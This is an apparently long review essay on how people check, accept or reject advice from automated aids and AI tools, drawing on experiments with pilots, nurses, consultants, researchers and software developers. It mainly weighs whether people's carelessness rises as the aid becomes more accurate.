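### Turning down good advice to look good

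People may also reject advice because of how following it would look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 people sorted blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After giving an answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. Their answer for one randomly chosen image determined whether they earned a $5 bonus. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn the result. Half knew the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

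People who expected the review switched answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others, even though the caller was a stranger with no power over their pay. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. They accepted a lower chance of winning the bonus to avoid appearing to rely on the AI, at an expected cost of only about 14 cents.

The earlier estimate that people's own answers were right about 25% of the time comes from these figures. People lost 2.7 correct answers for every 4.5 recommendations they rejected, so their own answers were about 60 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. Subtracting 60 points from the AI's 85% accuracy gives 25%. The true figure is probably lower, because people could reject a recommendation only when it differed from their own answer, and the AI was presumably right less often on those images than on average.

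The same thing happened when people's future earnings were at stake. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork for a similar task, with the chance of being rehired at double the pay. An HR specialist would score them, and some freelancers knew that she would see both their accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This group switched on 26.2% of images and was 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for freelancers whose reliance on the AI stayed private.

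Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was visible also spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, though the increase was only weakly significant. Those answers were no more accurate. Extra effort can therefore accompany worse decisions, at least on a task where looking longer doesn't help much. Almog also found no evidence that these freelancers got better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They rejected more of its recommendations, and their accuracy fell about as much as if they had chosen the extra rejections at random.

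Their fear of looking dependent was partly justified. Almog rehired some of the freelancers and paid them to predict who would be most accurate on the same task. These evaluators raised a person's score by about one point for each additional percentage point of accuracy, but lowered it by 0.36 for each additional percentage point of reliance on the AI. Even with this penalty, rejecting the advice would lower a freelancer's score overall. Switching 4.3 percentage points less often would gain her about 1.5 points, but the resulting loss of accuracy would lose her about 2.7.

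## Experiments that vary how often an aid is wrong

Long before AI advisers existed, psychologists studied whether reliable machines make people careless. Pilots spend much of a flight watching automated systems that rarely fail, and may not notice when one does. In a flight simulator, researchers can set how often the automation fails and count how many failures people catch.

### Monitoring automated aircraft systems

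In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored other systems for malfunctions. If the routine missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to catch it.

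Reliability in this experiment meant the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. This differs from stand-alone accuracy, because a routine that misses half of all malfunctions is still right most of the time if malfunctions are rare. Reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine kept changing. The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and a routine that alternates between low and high reliability is no less reliable on average than the two constant ones taken together. People apparently stayed alert because the routine's performance varied, not because it was poor. Later researchers nevertheless often cite the result as evidence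 that highly reliable automation makes people complacent.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues also had only one task, so this result gives little reason to expect that a better AI would make them careless, but it isn't strong evidence against the idea either. If people catch nearly every failure, reliability can't change their performance much, and a warning light is easier to judge than a job application.

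Other experiments did compare low with high reliability. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did all the monitoring themselves. Some of the drop in detection therefore came from having an aid at all.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels their monitoring was severely impaired. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system and when the monitoring task was more demanding.

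*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), an earlier account of this research, adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall. This doesn't show that trust caused the missed failures, because high reliability could have raised trust and weakened monitoring separately, and people who trust machines may differ from others in ways that affect how well they monitor.

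Researchers studying very reliable systems have to make failures rare, so they have few to count. Bailey and Scerbo tested whether participants could detect a single failure over three sessions. With one failure per person, each participant provides only one hit or miss, so a precise detection rate requires many participants. A single rare failure is also the situation that matters most in a cockpit, where a pilot may meet a particular failure once in a career.

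As in the hiring example at the start, an operator who catches a smaller share of an aid's misses can still end up with fewer errors if the aid misses less. If an aid misses 1 malfunction in 100 and the operator catches only 20% of those misses, 0.8 malfunctions in every 100 go unnoticed. With an aid that missed 10 in 100, the operator would have to catch 92% of the misses to match that. The monitoring experiments give good reason to believe that people catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare, at least when they have other work to do, but they don't show that a less accurate aid would leave fewer failures unnoticed.

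### More automation and more reliable automation

Researchers often group these experiments with a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments. But the meta-analysis compared systems that did more of the work with systems that did less, regardless of how often each was wrong. For instance, a system that recommends a treatment does more than one that only points out abnormal symptoms.

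Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (0.51) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

The trade-off looked much steeper where researchers compared systems that only provided information with systems that recommended or took an action. In those comparisons, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This figure seems to rest on only two experiments, because the published table doesn't report performance after a breakdown for the others that made the comparison. If it held up, it would be a serious warning about AI advisers, which usually recommend a decision. However, a breakdown is easier to notice than bad advice, because an AI that wrongly recommends an applicant looks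 the same as one that is working properly.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another automation researcher, doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on their parts. If they are right, the simulator results are a reason to test a particular workplace but a poor basis for forecasting how many errors its staff will miss.

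### Choosing not to check and failing to notice

People might catch fewer errors because they decide to check less, like the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model.

People might also keep trying but miss errors because their attention drifts when nothing happens or because they don't expect to find any. Similarly, in visual search experiments, where people look for targets such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, they miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, even if finding them is their only task.

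People who expect few errors can catch a smaller share of them without putting in less effort. Imagine a recruiter who reads every application with the same care. 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations look odd to her, and so do 10% of its right ones. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, an odd-looking recommendation has a 73% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the chance is 59%. She should reject the recommendation in both cases. At an error rate of 5%, the chance falls to 30%, so she should accept it.

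Her detection rate then drops from 80% to zero, although she reads as closely as before. She also makes better decisions than if she had kept rejecting whatever looked odd, which would correct four of the AI's errors in every 100 recommendations but create nine or ten new ones. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a low detection rate that people have become lazy, or that they would do better by catching more errors.

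Experiments can help separate these explanations by paying people for accuracy or warning them about errors. Someone who has chosen not to check should respond to both, because payment raises the value of catching an error and a believable warning makes errors seem more likely. Someone who expects few errors should respond to the warning, but payment may change little while she still thinks there is nothing to find. If the problem is drifting attention, payment and warnings may not fully restore detection, because people can't stay alert for hours simply by deciding to.

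Tracking people's eyes would also help, because a person who has chosen not to check won't have looked at the relevant gauge or document, whereas one whose attention failed may have looked straight at the error without noticing it.

Evidence on money and accountability suggests that people rely on aids partly by choice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated this caution, even though the advice was usually wrong. When participants were rewarded for accuracy, they sought the advice less, overrode it more often and got more answers right. The paper compares this with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that people followed bad automated recommendations less often when they were accountable for accuracy.

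But the reward only partly restored people's willingness to say that they didn't know, which stayed far below its level without AI. Participants may have believed that the AI knew the answer, and a reward gives people little reason to question advice they think is right, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily due to inattention.

Warnings and practice have worked less well. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's bad advice or to overlook problems it fails to report. They argued that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. If people were only making a sensible choice about when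 to check, it would be hard to explain why instructions fail, because a convincing instruction should change that choice.

In a review of complacency research, MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes a study of individual differences that also suggests that attention plays a role. Forty students monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who scored high for complacency were worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had neglected the automation to concentrate on their other work, they should have been better at that work. Complacency scores also rose with proneness to boredom (a correlation of 0.60) and to everyday mental lapses (0.71). With only 40 students and no random assignment of personality, this is suggestive at best.

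The aid's reliability affected monitoring only when people had other tasks to do at the same time. If rare failures were enough to dull attention, reliability should also have affected people who only monitored. This pattern fits a deliberate choice about where to put effort, but it also fits a limit on how much people can attend to at once.

Both explanations are probably right, in different settings. Drifting attention seems more likely over long sessions with several tasks and few failures. Choice better explains why Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. They had read how accurate their algorithm was and seen it make only a mistake or two, so a long run of successes can't have made them less attentive.

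### Bad suggestions at the start of a task

In monitoring experiments, people can learn about the automation by watching it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also learn how accurate an AI is by reviewing its suggestions one by one. In the study, 2,784 online workers reviewed greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

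Everyone reviewed the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven were the same for everyone, with four wrong and three correct. The researchers scored only the answers to these seven, counting an answer as right if the participant accepted a correct suggestion or rejected a wrong one.

The first three suggestions had no meaningful effect on accuracy, the share of wrong suggestions participants accepted, or the share of right ones they rejected. If three good suggestions had made people relax, they should have accepted more of the later wrong ones. Beck and colleagues propose that participants either already held firm beliefs about AI or judged each suggestion afresh.

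However, participants don't seem to have been told whether their answers were right as they worked, so they could lose confidence in the AI only if they noticed its early errors. The later suggestions were wrong more than half the time, so anyone who relaxed after a good start would soon have had reason to be more careful. The experiment is therefore a fair test of first impressions but a poor test of how people behave when an AI is nearly always right.

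Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. By the reasoning above, this counts only slightly against the idea that people were choosing to check less, because the bonus was worth 7.5 pence to the average participant, less than 4% of the £1.95 fee.

Many participants may have been unable to spot the errors, however hard they tried. They rejected 82% of suggestions with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those with a number from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required an understanding of the reporting rules.

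The third thing Beck and colleagues varied was how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The extra work led them to reject fewer suggestions, which is the experiment's best evidence that people were choosing how much effort to make. As a result, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

Yet they were about as accurate with the extra work (68%) as without it (66%), and the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical analysis. People who had to supply a figure also rejected fewer correct suggestions, perhaps because looking for a better number showed them that the suggestion was right. According to the paper's abstract, the requirement "reduced human engagement", but a firm that cares about final decisions would have been no worse off for imposing it.

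Time spent was a poor guide to how well participants judged suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones, so whatever made them reject a suggestion did not slow them down. Participants' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were somewhat more accurate and let fewer errors through, but also rejected more good suggestions.

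Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. We would expect this when an AI is wrong in four of every seven cases, because almost any extra suspicion then improves accuracy. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the same suspicion could easily reduce accuracy.

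### Missing more errors in the same time

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that people can miss more errors while taking nearly as long, whereas people who miss errors because they check less should also work faster. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Every participant judged some responses alone and others with GPT-4's verdict, which they arranged to be right 80% of the time.

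This experiment varied access to the AI while keeping its accuracy constant, and measured both time and missed errors. The table shows the results for a verdict alone and for a verdict with a written explanation. The error rates cover only the cases in which the AI's verdict was wrong, whether or not participants saw it.

| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors: seconds per case | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
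| Tutors: wrong when the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Online workers: seconds per case | 7.2 | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| Online workers: wrong when the AI was wrong | 54% | 76% | 80% |

Seeing the AI's verdict saved people less than a second but made them much more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. When they also saw an explanation, they took far longer and were wrong even more often. They presumably spent much of the extra time reading the explanation rather than testing it. A researcher who measured only time would have concluded that explanations made people more careful.

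A small loss of effort seems unlikely to explain so many extra errors. More likely, the verdict changed how people read the case. It also drew them towards right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.3% for tutors and from 71.4% to 74.2% for online workers, though both groups would have done better by copying the AI.

By contrast, in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, a deceiving AI saved people less time than a helpful one, perhaps because they grew suspicious. People may slow down for a poor AI mainly when they have something to check. Viewers who doubt an answer can go back to the video, but a tutor who doubts a verdict on praise has nothing more to consult.

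### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

The strongest evidence that people make mistakes by following an AI comes from nursing. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods studied an AI tool that warns of emergencies in intensive care. They described the results for a general audience in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

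The participants were 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten real past cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who turned out to need emergency attention than about the others.

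The study measured performance by how much more concern participants expressed about emergencies than about other patients. The AI's most accurate predictions improved performance by 53% to 67% compared with no AI, and its most misleading ones reduced it by 96% to 120%. For example, if participants without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, the accurate predictions would widen that gap to between 4.6 and 5.0 points. The misleading ones would nearly eliminate the gap or reverse it, leaving participants more worried about the patients in less danger.

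The algorithm did badly on some of these cases that the nurses had found easy without AI, so they should have been able to catch its errors. They still misjudged the patients when they saw the misleading prediction. Adding highlighted notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The notes alone had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker.

According to AI Frontiers, lack of effort wasn't to blame, because participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong. But someone who had barely looked at the patient's data couldn't have told either. To rule out lack of effort, the researchers would need to show that participants studied the data as closely with the AI's prediction as without it. The AI Frontiers explanation is plausible given the tutoring results, where people missed more errors despite spending nearly the same amount of time.

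The tool could still help on average, even though misleading predictions hurt performance more than good ones improved it. If every prediction were as good or as misleading as these extremes, participants would do better with the AI as long as fewer than about 31% of predictions were misleading, even on the figures least favourable to it. A hospital might reject the tool anyway, because a missed emergency can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes.

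Morey and colleagues compared good and bad predictions from one tool, so their results can't show whether nurses would check less if the tool became more accurate. The results do weaken the case for making the tool less accurate. If nurses follow predictions they should reject, a tool that makes fewer bad predictions should lead to better decisions, unless the improvement makes nurses considerably more trusting than they already are.

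People don't always do worse when an AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers an AI rated most likely, with a short explanation of each, on questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second change could be due to chance. Showing two answers may have stopped people from settling on the first answer they saw. But people answering alone got only 28.4% of these questions right, so there were few correct answers that the AI could have led them to change.

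### The comparisons side by side

The table includes only comparisons in which the quality of the aid or its advice differed. A dash means that the comparison does not establish the outcome.

| Study | Error rates compared | Effort | Errors caught | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, several tasks | Constant or alternating reliability | – | Far fewer with constant reliability | – |
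| Parasuraman and colleagues, monitoring only | Low or high reliability | – | No difference | – |
| May and colleagues | Low or high reliability | – | Fewer with high reliability | – |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Lower or higher reliability | – | Fewer with higher reliability | – |
| Dell'Acqua | Wrong 25% or 15% of the time | 30.2 seconds per case, falling to 18.8 with the better AI | Smaller share with the better AI, on doubtful figures | 75.4% and 74.4%, a gap that could be chance |
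| Agarwal and colleagues, stage 2 | Uninformative or real AI assessments | 48.3 seconds per case, falling to 44.6 with real assessments | – | 68.9%, rising to 72.3% with real assessments |
| Beck and colleagues | First three suggestions all wrong or all right | – | No difference on later cases | No difference on later cases |
| Morey and colleagues | Most misleading or most accurate predictions | – | – | 96–120% worse than without AI, or 53–67% better |

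## Consultants, analysts and programmers using generative AI

In most of the experiments so far, an AI gave a verdict, a probability or a figure, and a person accepted or rejected it. Consultants, analysts and programmers instead have generative AI draft a memo or write code, then decide how much of the result to read, change or throw away. Most studies of this work either experimentally compare people with and without access to AI or follow people as they start using it. They show what people do with a capable tool, but not whether a more accurate one would lower their effort.

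Missed AI errors are also harder to count in this kind of work. A recruiter's decision either matches the algorithm's recommendation or doesn't, but a consultant can keep an AI's argument, reverse its conclusion and rewrite half of its sentences. Researchers therefore often grade the finished work and infer how carefully people checked the AI's output.

### Consultants at Boston Consulting Group

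After the recruiter experiment, Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues ran a larger one with Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the results in *Organization Science*. The experiment covered 758 consultants, about 7% of those at the firm who don't manage others, and used GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it in April 2023. The article came out in March 2026, but GPT-4 is several generations older than leading models of late 2026 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

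All the consultants first did a task without help, to measure their baseline skill. The researchers then randomly assigned each to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on using it well. About half (385) worked on tasks that GPT-4 handled well. The other 373 worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would go wrong without careful guidance.

In the easier tasks, consultants worked through the launch of a new shoe for a neglected market. They proposed ideas, divided the footwear market into segments, drafted a press release and wrote a memo to inspire staff, among other things. In the harder task, they advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4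 tended to get it wrong if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and the files.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
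| Brand case: quality of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 completed more of the shoe tasks, worked faster and produced better answers. The graders didn't know who had used AI, and the gains were larger when students with experience of footwear design marked the work. Consultants who had done badly on the first task gained the most, but the others gained too.

On the brand case, GPT-4 made consultants much more likely to recommend the wrong brand. The abstract describes those with AI as 19% less likely to be right, but 19 is the drop in percentage points from the 84% who were right without AI. The relative drop was about 23%.

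Comparing the two halves can't show how people respond to an AI that they know to be more accurate. GPT-4 was good at one task and bad at the other, but the tasks also differed in almost every other way, and consultants had no obvious way of telling that GPT-4 would do worse on the brand case.

### Did the consultants stop paying attention?

According to the article, consultants relied too much on the AI, a problem it describes with the recruiter study's phrase "falling asleep at the wheel". Its direct evidence on effort is the time they took. Consultants with GPT-4 spent 18% less time on the brand case than those without it, and those who also had the training spent 30% less. However, consultants with GPT-4 also finished the shoe tasks about a quarter faster, and their work on those tasks improved.

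Trained consultants saved the most time on the brand case and made the most mistakes, although the gap in mistakes between GPT-4 users with and without training could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The training may have made consultants more trusting of GPT-4, or better at getting it to do the whole case. Either would fit the idea that people erred because they had stopped thinking for themselves.

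But consultants could also have finished quickly because they accepted a wrong answer. A consultant who examined GPT-4's answer and found it convincing would finish sooner than one who spotted the flaw and had to work out a new answer. The article's explanation requires that working quickly caused the errors. Average times for three groups can't show which explanation is right.

Mollick, one of the researchers, reports in *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from his book *Co-Intelligence*, that most participants simply pasted in the questions and got very good answers. Pasting is better evidence of low effort than a short completion time. But Mollick gives no figure, and he is describing the shoe tasks, where pasting worked. The consultants' platform saved every prompt and reply, so the researchers could have measured how much of GPT-4's text the consultants kept in their final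 answers. The study's main results include neither this comparison nor a count of how many consultants went back to the interviews to test GPT-4's conclusion.

The experiment measures speed and correctness, and its researchers infer the consultants' disengagement. Mollick explicitly bases this inference on Dell'Acqua's earlier study of recruiters, which he says "points to what happened" with the consultants. The consultants' results therefore can't independently confirm the recruiter study, because that study is the reason carelessness looks like the cause.

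GPT-4 may also have misled people who were paying attention. Its answers were well argued, and the article cites later work by several of the same researchers on how such models' output persuades professionals who try to check it. The consultants' scores for coherent and persuasive reasoning support this. Those who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while those who chose the right brand without AI scored about 6. The two groups ended up right or wrong for different reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate GPT-4's effect on the writing. But it suggests that a manager reading the recommendations could easily have preferred a wrong one, which matters because someone else reviews much of a consultant's work.

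Most consultants were still thinking about the task. If GPT-4's usual answer was wrong, the 60% to 71% who recommended the right brand must have corrected it or guided it to a better one. They had an incentive to do well because the firm gave everyone who made an honest effort, except the worst 5%, recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and told supervisors about the best 20%. The firm did not reward speed, although anyone who finished the brand case early could move on to the next part of the experiment.

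A model of late 2026 might well solve the brand case. Consultants who copied its answer would then be right, and the loss in this experiment would become a gain. The article makes the general point that a new model can bring more tasks within AI's abilities. The experiment doesn't show how many consultants would catch a newer model's mistakes, which would be rarer and probably harder to see.

### Researchers looking for errors in published studies

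Analysts often have to rerun other people's numbers and look for mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with this. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science article, find errors in its code and data, and propose further checks on its conclusions.

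Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. In a third group, ChatGPT led the work, and team members had to pass everything through it without reading the article or looking at the code themselves. The events ran from February to November 2024, with GPT-4 at first and GPT-4o later. GPT-4 is about three and a half years older than the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-4o more than two years older.

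| | People only | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken, if they succeeded | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the article's claims, such as a wrongly defined key variable, as teams without it. After adjustment for the article, the software and the team's experience, the difference is about one major error per team, plus or minus about 0.7. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

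The poor results of the teams that ChatGPT led show what it could do in 2024 when people mostly passed messages to and from it. They are little evidence of human carelessness, because the rules stopped people from checking. The relevant comparison for effort is between people who worked alone and people who had ChatGPT but could read everything themselves.

The teams weren't short of time, as the average team in either group still had about five and a half hours left after reproducing the results. Teams with ChatGPT also reported no more nonexistent errors than teams without it. The shortfall was mostly in statistical analysis errors, while the two groups found almost exactly the same number of data preparation errors.

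Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it, while skilled coders working without it may have tried harder because their professional pride was at stake. Everyone knew which group they were in, and nobody was rewarded for finding more errors, since all participants became co-authors of the paper however their team did. This is a plausible account of how AI could crowd out effort, but the researchers didn't measure how closely anyone read the code.

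Two details fit poorly with the idea that relying on the chatbot made people careless. First, among the teams that could use ChatGPT freely, those that sent it fewer prompts found fewer errors, when we would expect them to find more. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and hard-working teams may both send more prompts and find more errors. Second, people working alone in Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than every other group. ChatGPT could run code in Python but not in Stata, so part of the gap may come from how poorly the tool suited the work.

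A second measure of error detection makes the result look weaker. The organisers had chosen some articles because they already knew of errors in them, so they could calculate the share of known errors that each team missed. Their regression implies that people missed roughly 78% without ChatGPT and roughly 82% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike the count of major errors, this measure includes minor errors and leaves out any that the organisers hadn't known about. Still, if ChatGPT had badly damaged people's ability to find mistakes, both measures should show it clearly.

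The articles' human authors made these errors, so the experiment can show whether having an AI makes people worse at searching for mistakes in general, but not how often they catch the AI's own mistakes. People who let ChatGPT look for errors for them might still check what it told them.

In focus groups afterwards, people who had used ChatGPT as an assistant said it had sped up their work. On average, they had taken 11 minutes longer to reproduce the results, though that difference could be due to chance. The work may have felt faster than it was, as with the chatbot users whom Yu and colleagues timed on small tasks.

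### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies record almost everything their programmers do, so researchers can study programmers over longer periods. A developer who wants to change a product's code submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026.

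In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The extra pull requests were larger than before and included more new features and bug fixes, so they weren't padding. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

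The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more of them than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment. But developers reverted (undid) merged changes no more often than before, and the rate of later fixes didn't change either.

This looks like the pattern Dell'Acqua warned of, in which people check AI's work less as it improves. During the study, Anthropic released three increasingly capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. But the company's records don't include which model each developer was using, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the three. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so these developers' tools were far closer to those of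 late 2026 than the consultants' were.

The volume of work also grew, which alone could have reduced how closely each pull request was reviewed. A reviewer who works as hard as before on twice as many pull requests can spend only half as long on each. Because the pull requests were also larger, the time per line would fall even further. Her effort on each pull request drops even though her diligence and her trust in the AI haven't changed. She resembles the worker in Qi and Wang's model, who reviews each project less closely to complete more of them.

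The target may also have mattered. The company measured success by merged pull requests, so a reviewer who delayed one to ask questions was holding down the number everyone was trying to raise. Better AI, more work or the target could each produce quick approvals, and in this company all three happened at the same time.

### What time pressure does to programmers

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, isolated one of these causes, time pressure. They recruited 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. They did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they used the experiment to test a new way of measuring reliance.

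Their method compares what a person did with what she would have had to do without AI. Software records her keystrokes, clicks and screens and divides the work into steps. For each step that involved AI, a language model (GPT-5.2) estimates the steps an average person would have needed to get the same result alone. If *n* is the number of steps she actually took and *m* is the number in the imagined version without AI, then

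offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

A developer who finishes a task in 60 steps with AI instead of 100 without it scores 0.4, meaning the AI saved her 40% of the steps.

Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours. Their scores on a questionnaire about mental load were almost identical (3.63 and 3.56), so the questionnaire alone would have missed the difference. The developers with one hour also put the AI's output straight into their work in 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often (16% compared with 23%).

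These figures suggest that workload alone can make people accept more code as is. If so, the reviewers at He's company may have approved changes with little scrutiny because they were busy, and might have done the same with a worse AI. The two groups are only loosely comparable, though, because the freelancers were writing code and the reviewers were judging code that a colleague had submitted.

The score also has limits as a measure of effort. It counts all steps equally, so typing a line may count as much as understanding an algorithm. It depends on a model's guess about what a person would have done, although human judges found at least 85% of a sample of these guesses plausible. It doesn't separate the writing a developer handed over to the AI from the checking she skipped. Someone who lets the AI write everything and then studies it carefully could score highly, because writing it all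 by hand would have taken far more steps. The record of how people used each output is a better indication of whether they checked it.

After the task, each developer answered ten questions about how the finished application worked. Developers with higher scores for reliance on AI understood it slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, which with 40 people could easily be chance. Padmakumar and colleagues report a stronger correlation, −0.44, after excluding a group who had both relied heavily on AI and understood their code. Excluding people who don't fit a trend makes the correlation stronger, so the weaker figure is more trustworthy. Several people in the excluded group had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may have relied on it heavily while working hard to learn from it.

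Claude and ChatGPT were the main tools in 70% of the recordings. Participants chose their own tools, so the experiment doesn't represent any single model. But researchers could use its method to test the effect of accuracy on programming directly, by giving some developers a weaker model and others a stronger one and comparing how much work each group handed over.

### Why flat revert rates settle little

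The steady revert rate at He's company is reassuring at first sight. If reviewers had been letting bad code through, developers should have had to undo more of it. But a revert happens only after a defect has slipped past the reviewers and somebody has noticed it, so the rate depends on three things:

- how many pull requests contain a serious defect
- what share of those defects reviewers catch
- what share of the remaining defects somebody later notices and reverts

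The table shows how these can change while the revert rate stays the same. It uses made-up numbers for 1,000 pull requests and assumes that developers fix whatever reviewers catch, then merge the change.

| | Before AI | With AI, cleaner code | With AI, fewer defects noticed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a serious defect | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Defects caught in review | 30 | 5 | 10 |
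| Defects that reach the product | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Defects later noticed and reverted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In both columns with AI, reviewers are much less careful and catch 20% of defects instead of 60%. In the middle column this does no harm, because the AI writes better code than people did. In the right-hand column, twice as many defects reach the product, but people notice a smaller share of them. The revert rate is 1% in both columns, so we can't use it to distinguish these cases. It would also stay at 1% if the code were no better but automated reviewers caught everything that people used to catch.

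People might notice fewer of the defects in AI-written code. A developer who wrote a piece of code can often tell when it isn't working properly, but one who approved an AI's version after a glance may not. Some flaws, such as security holes, can remain in a product for years before they cause trouble. Most of the company's AI-authored pull requests were also recent. Their number rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so many had been in use for less than six months.

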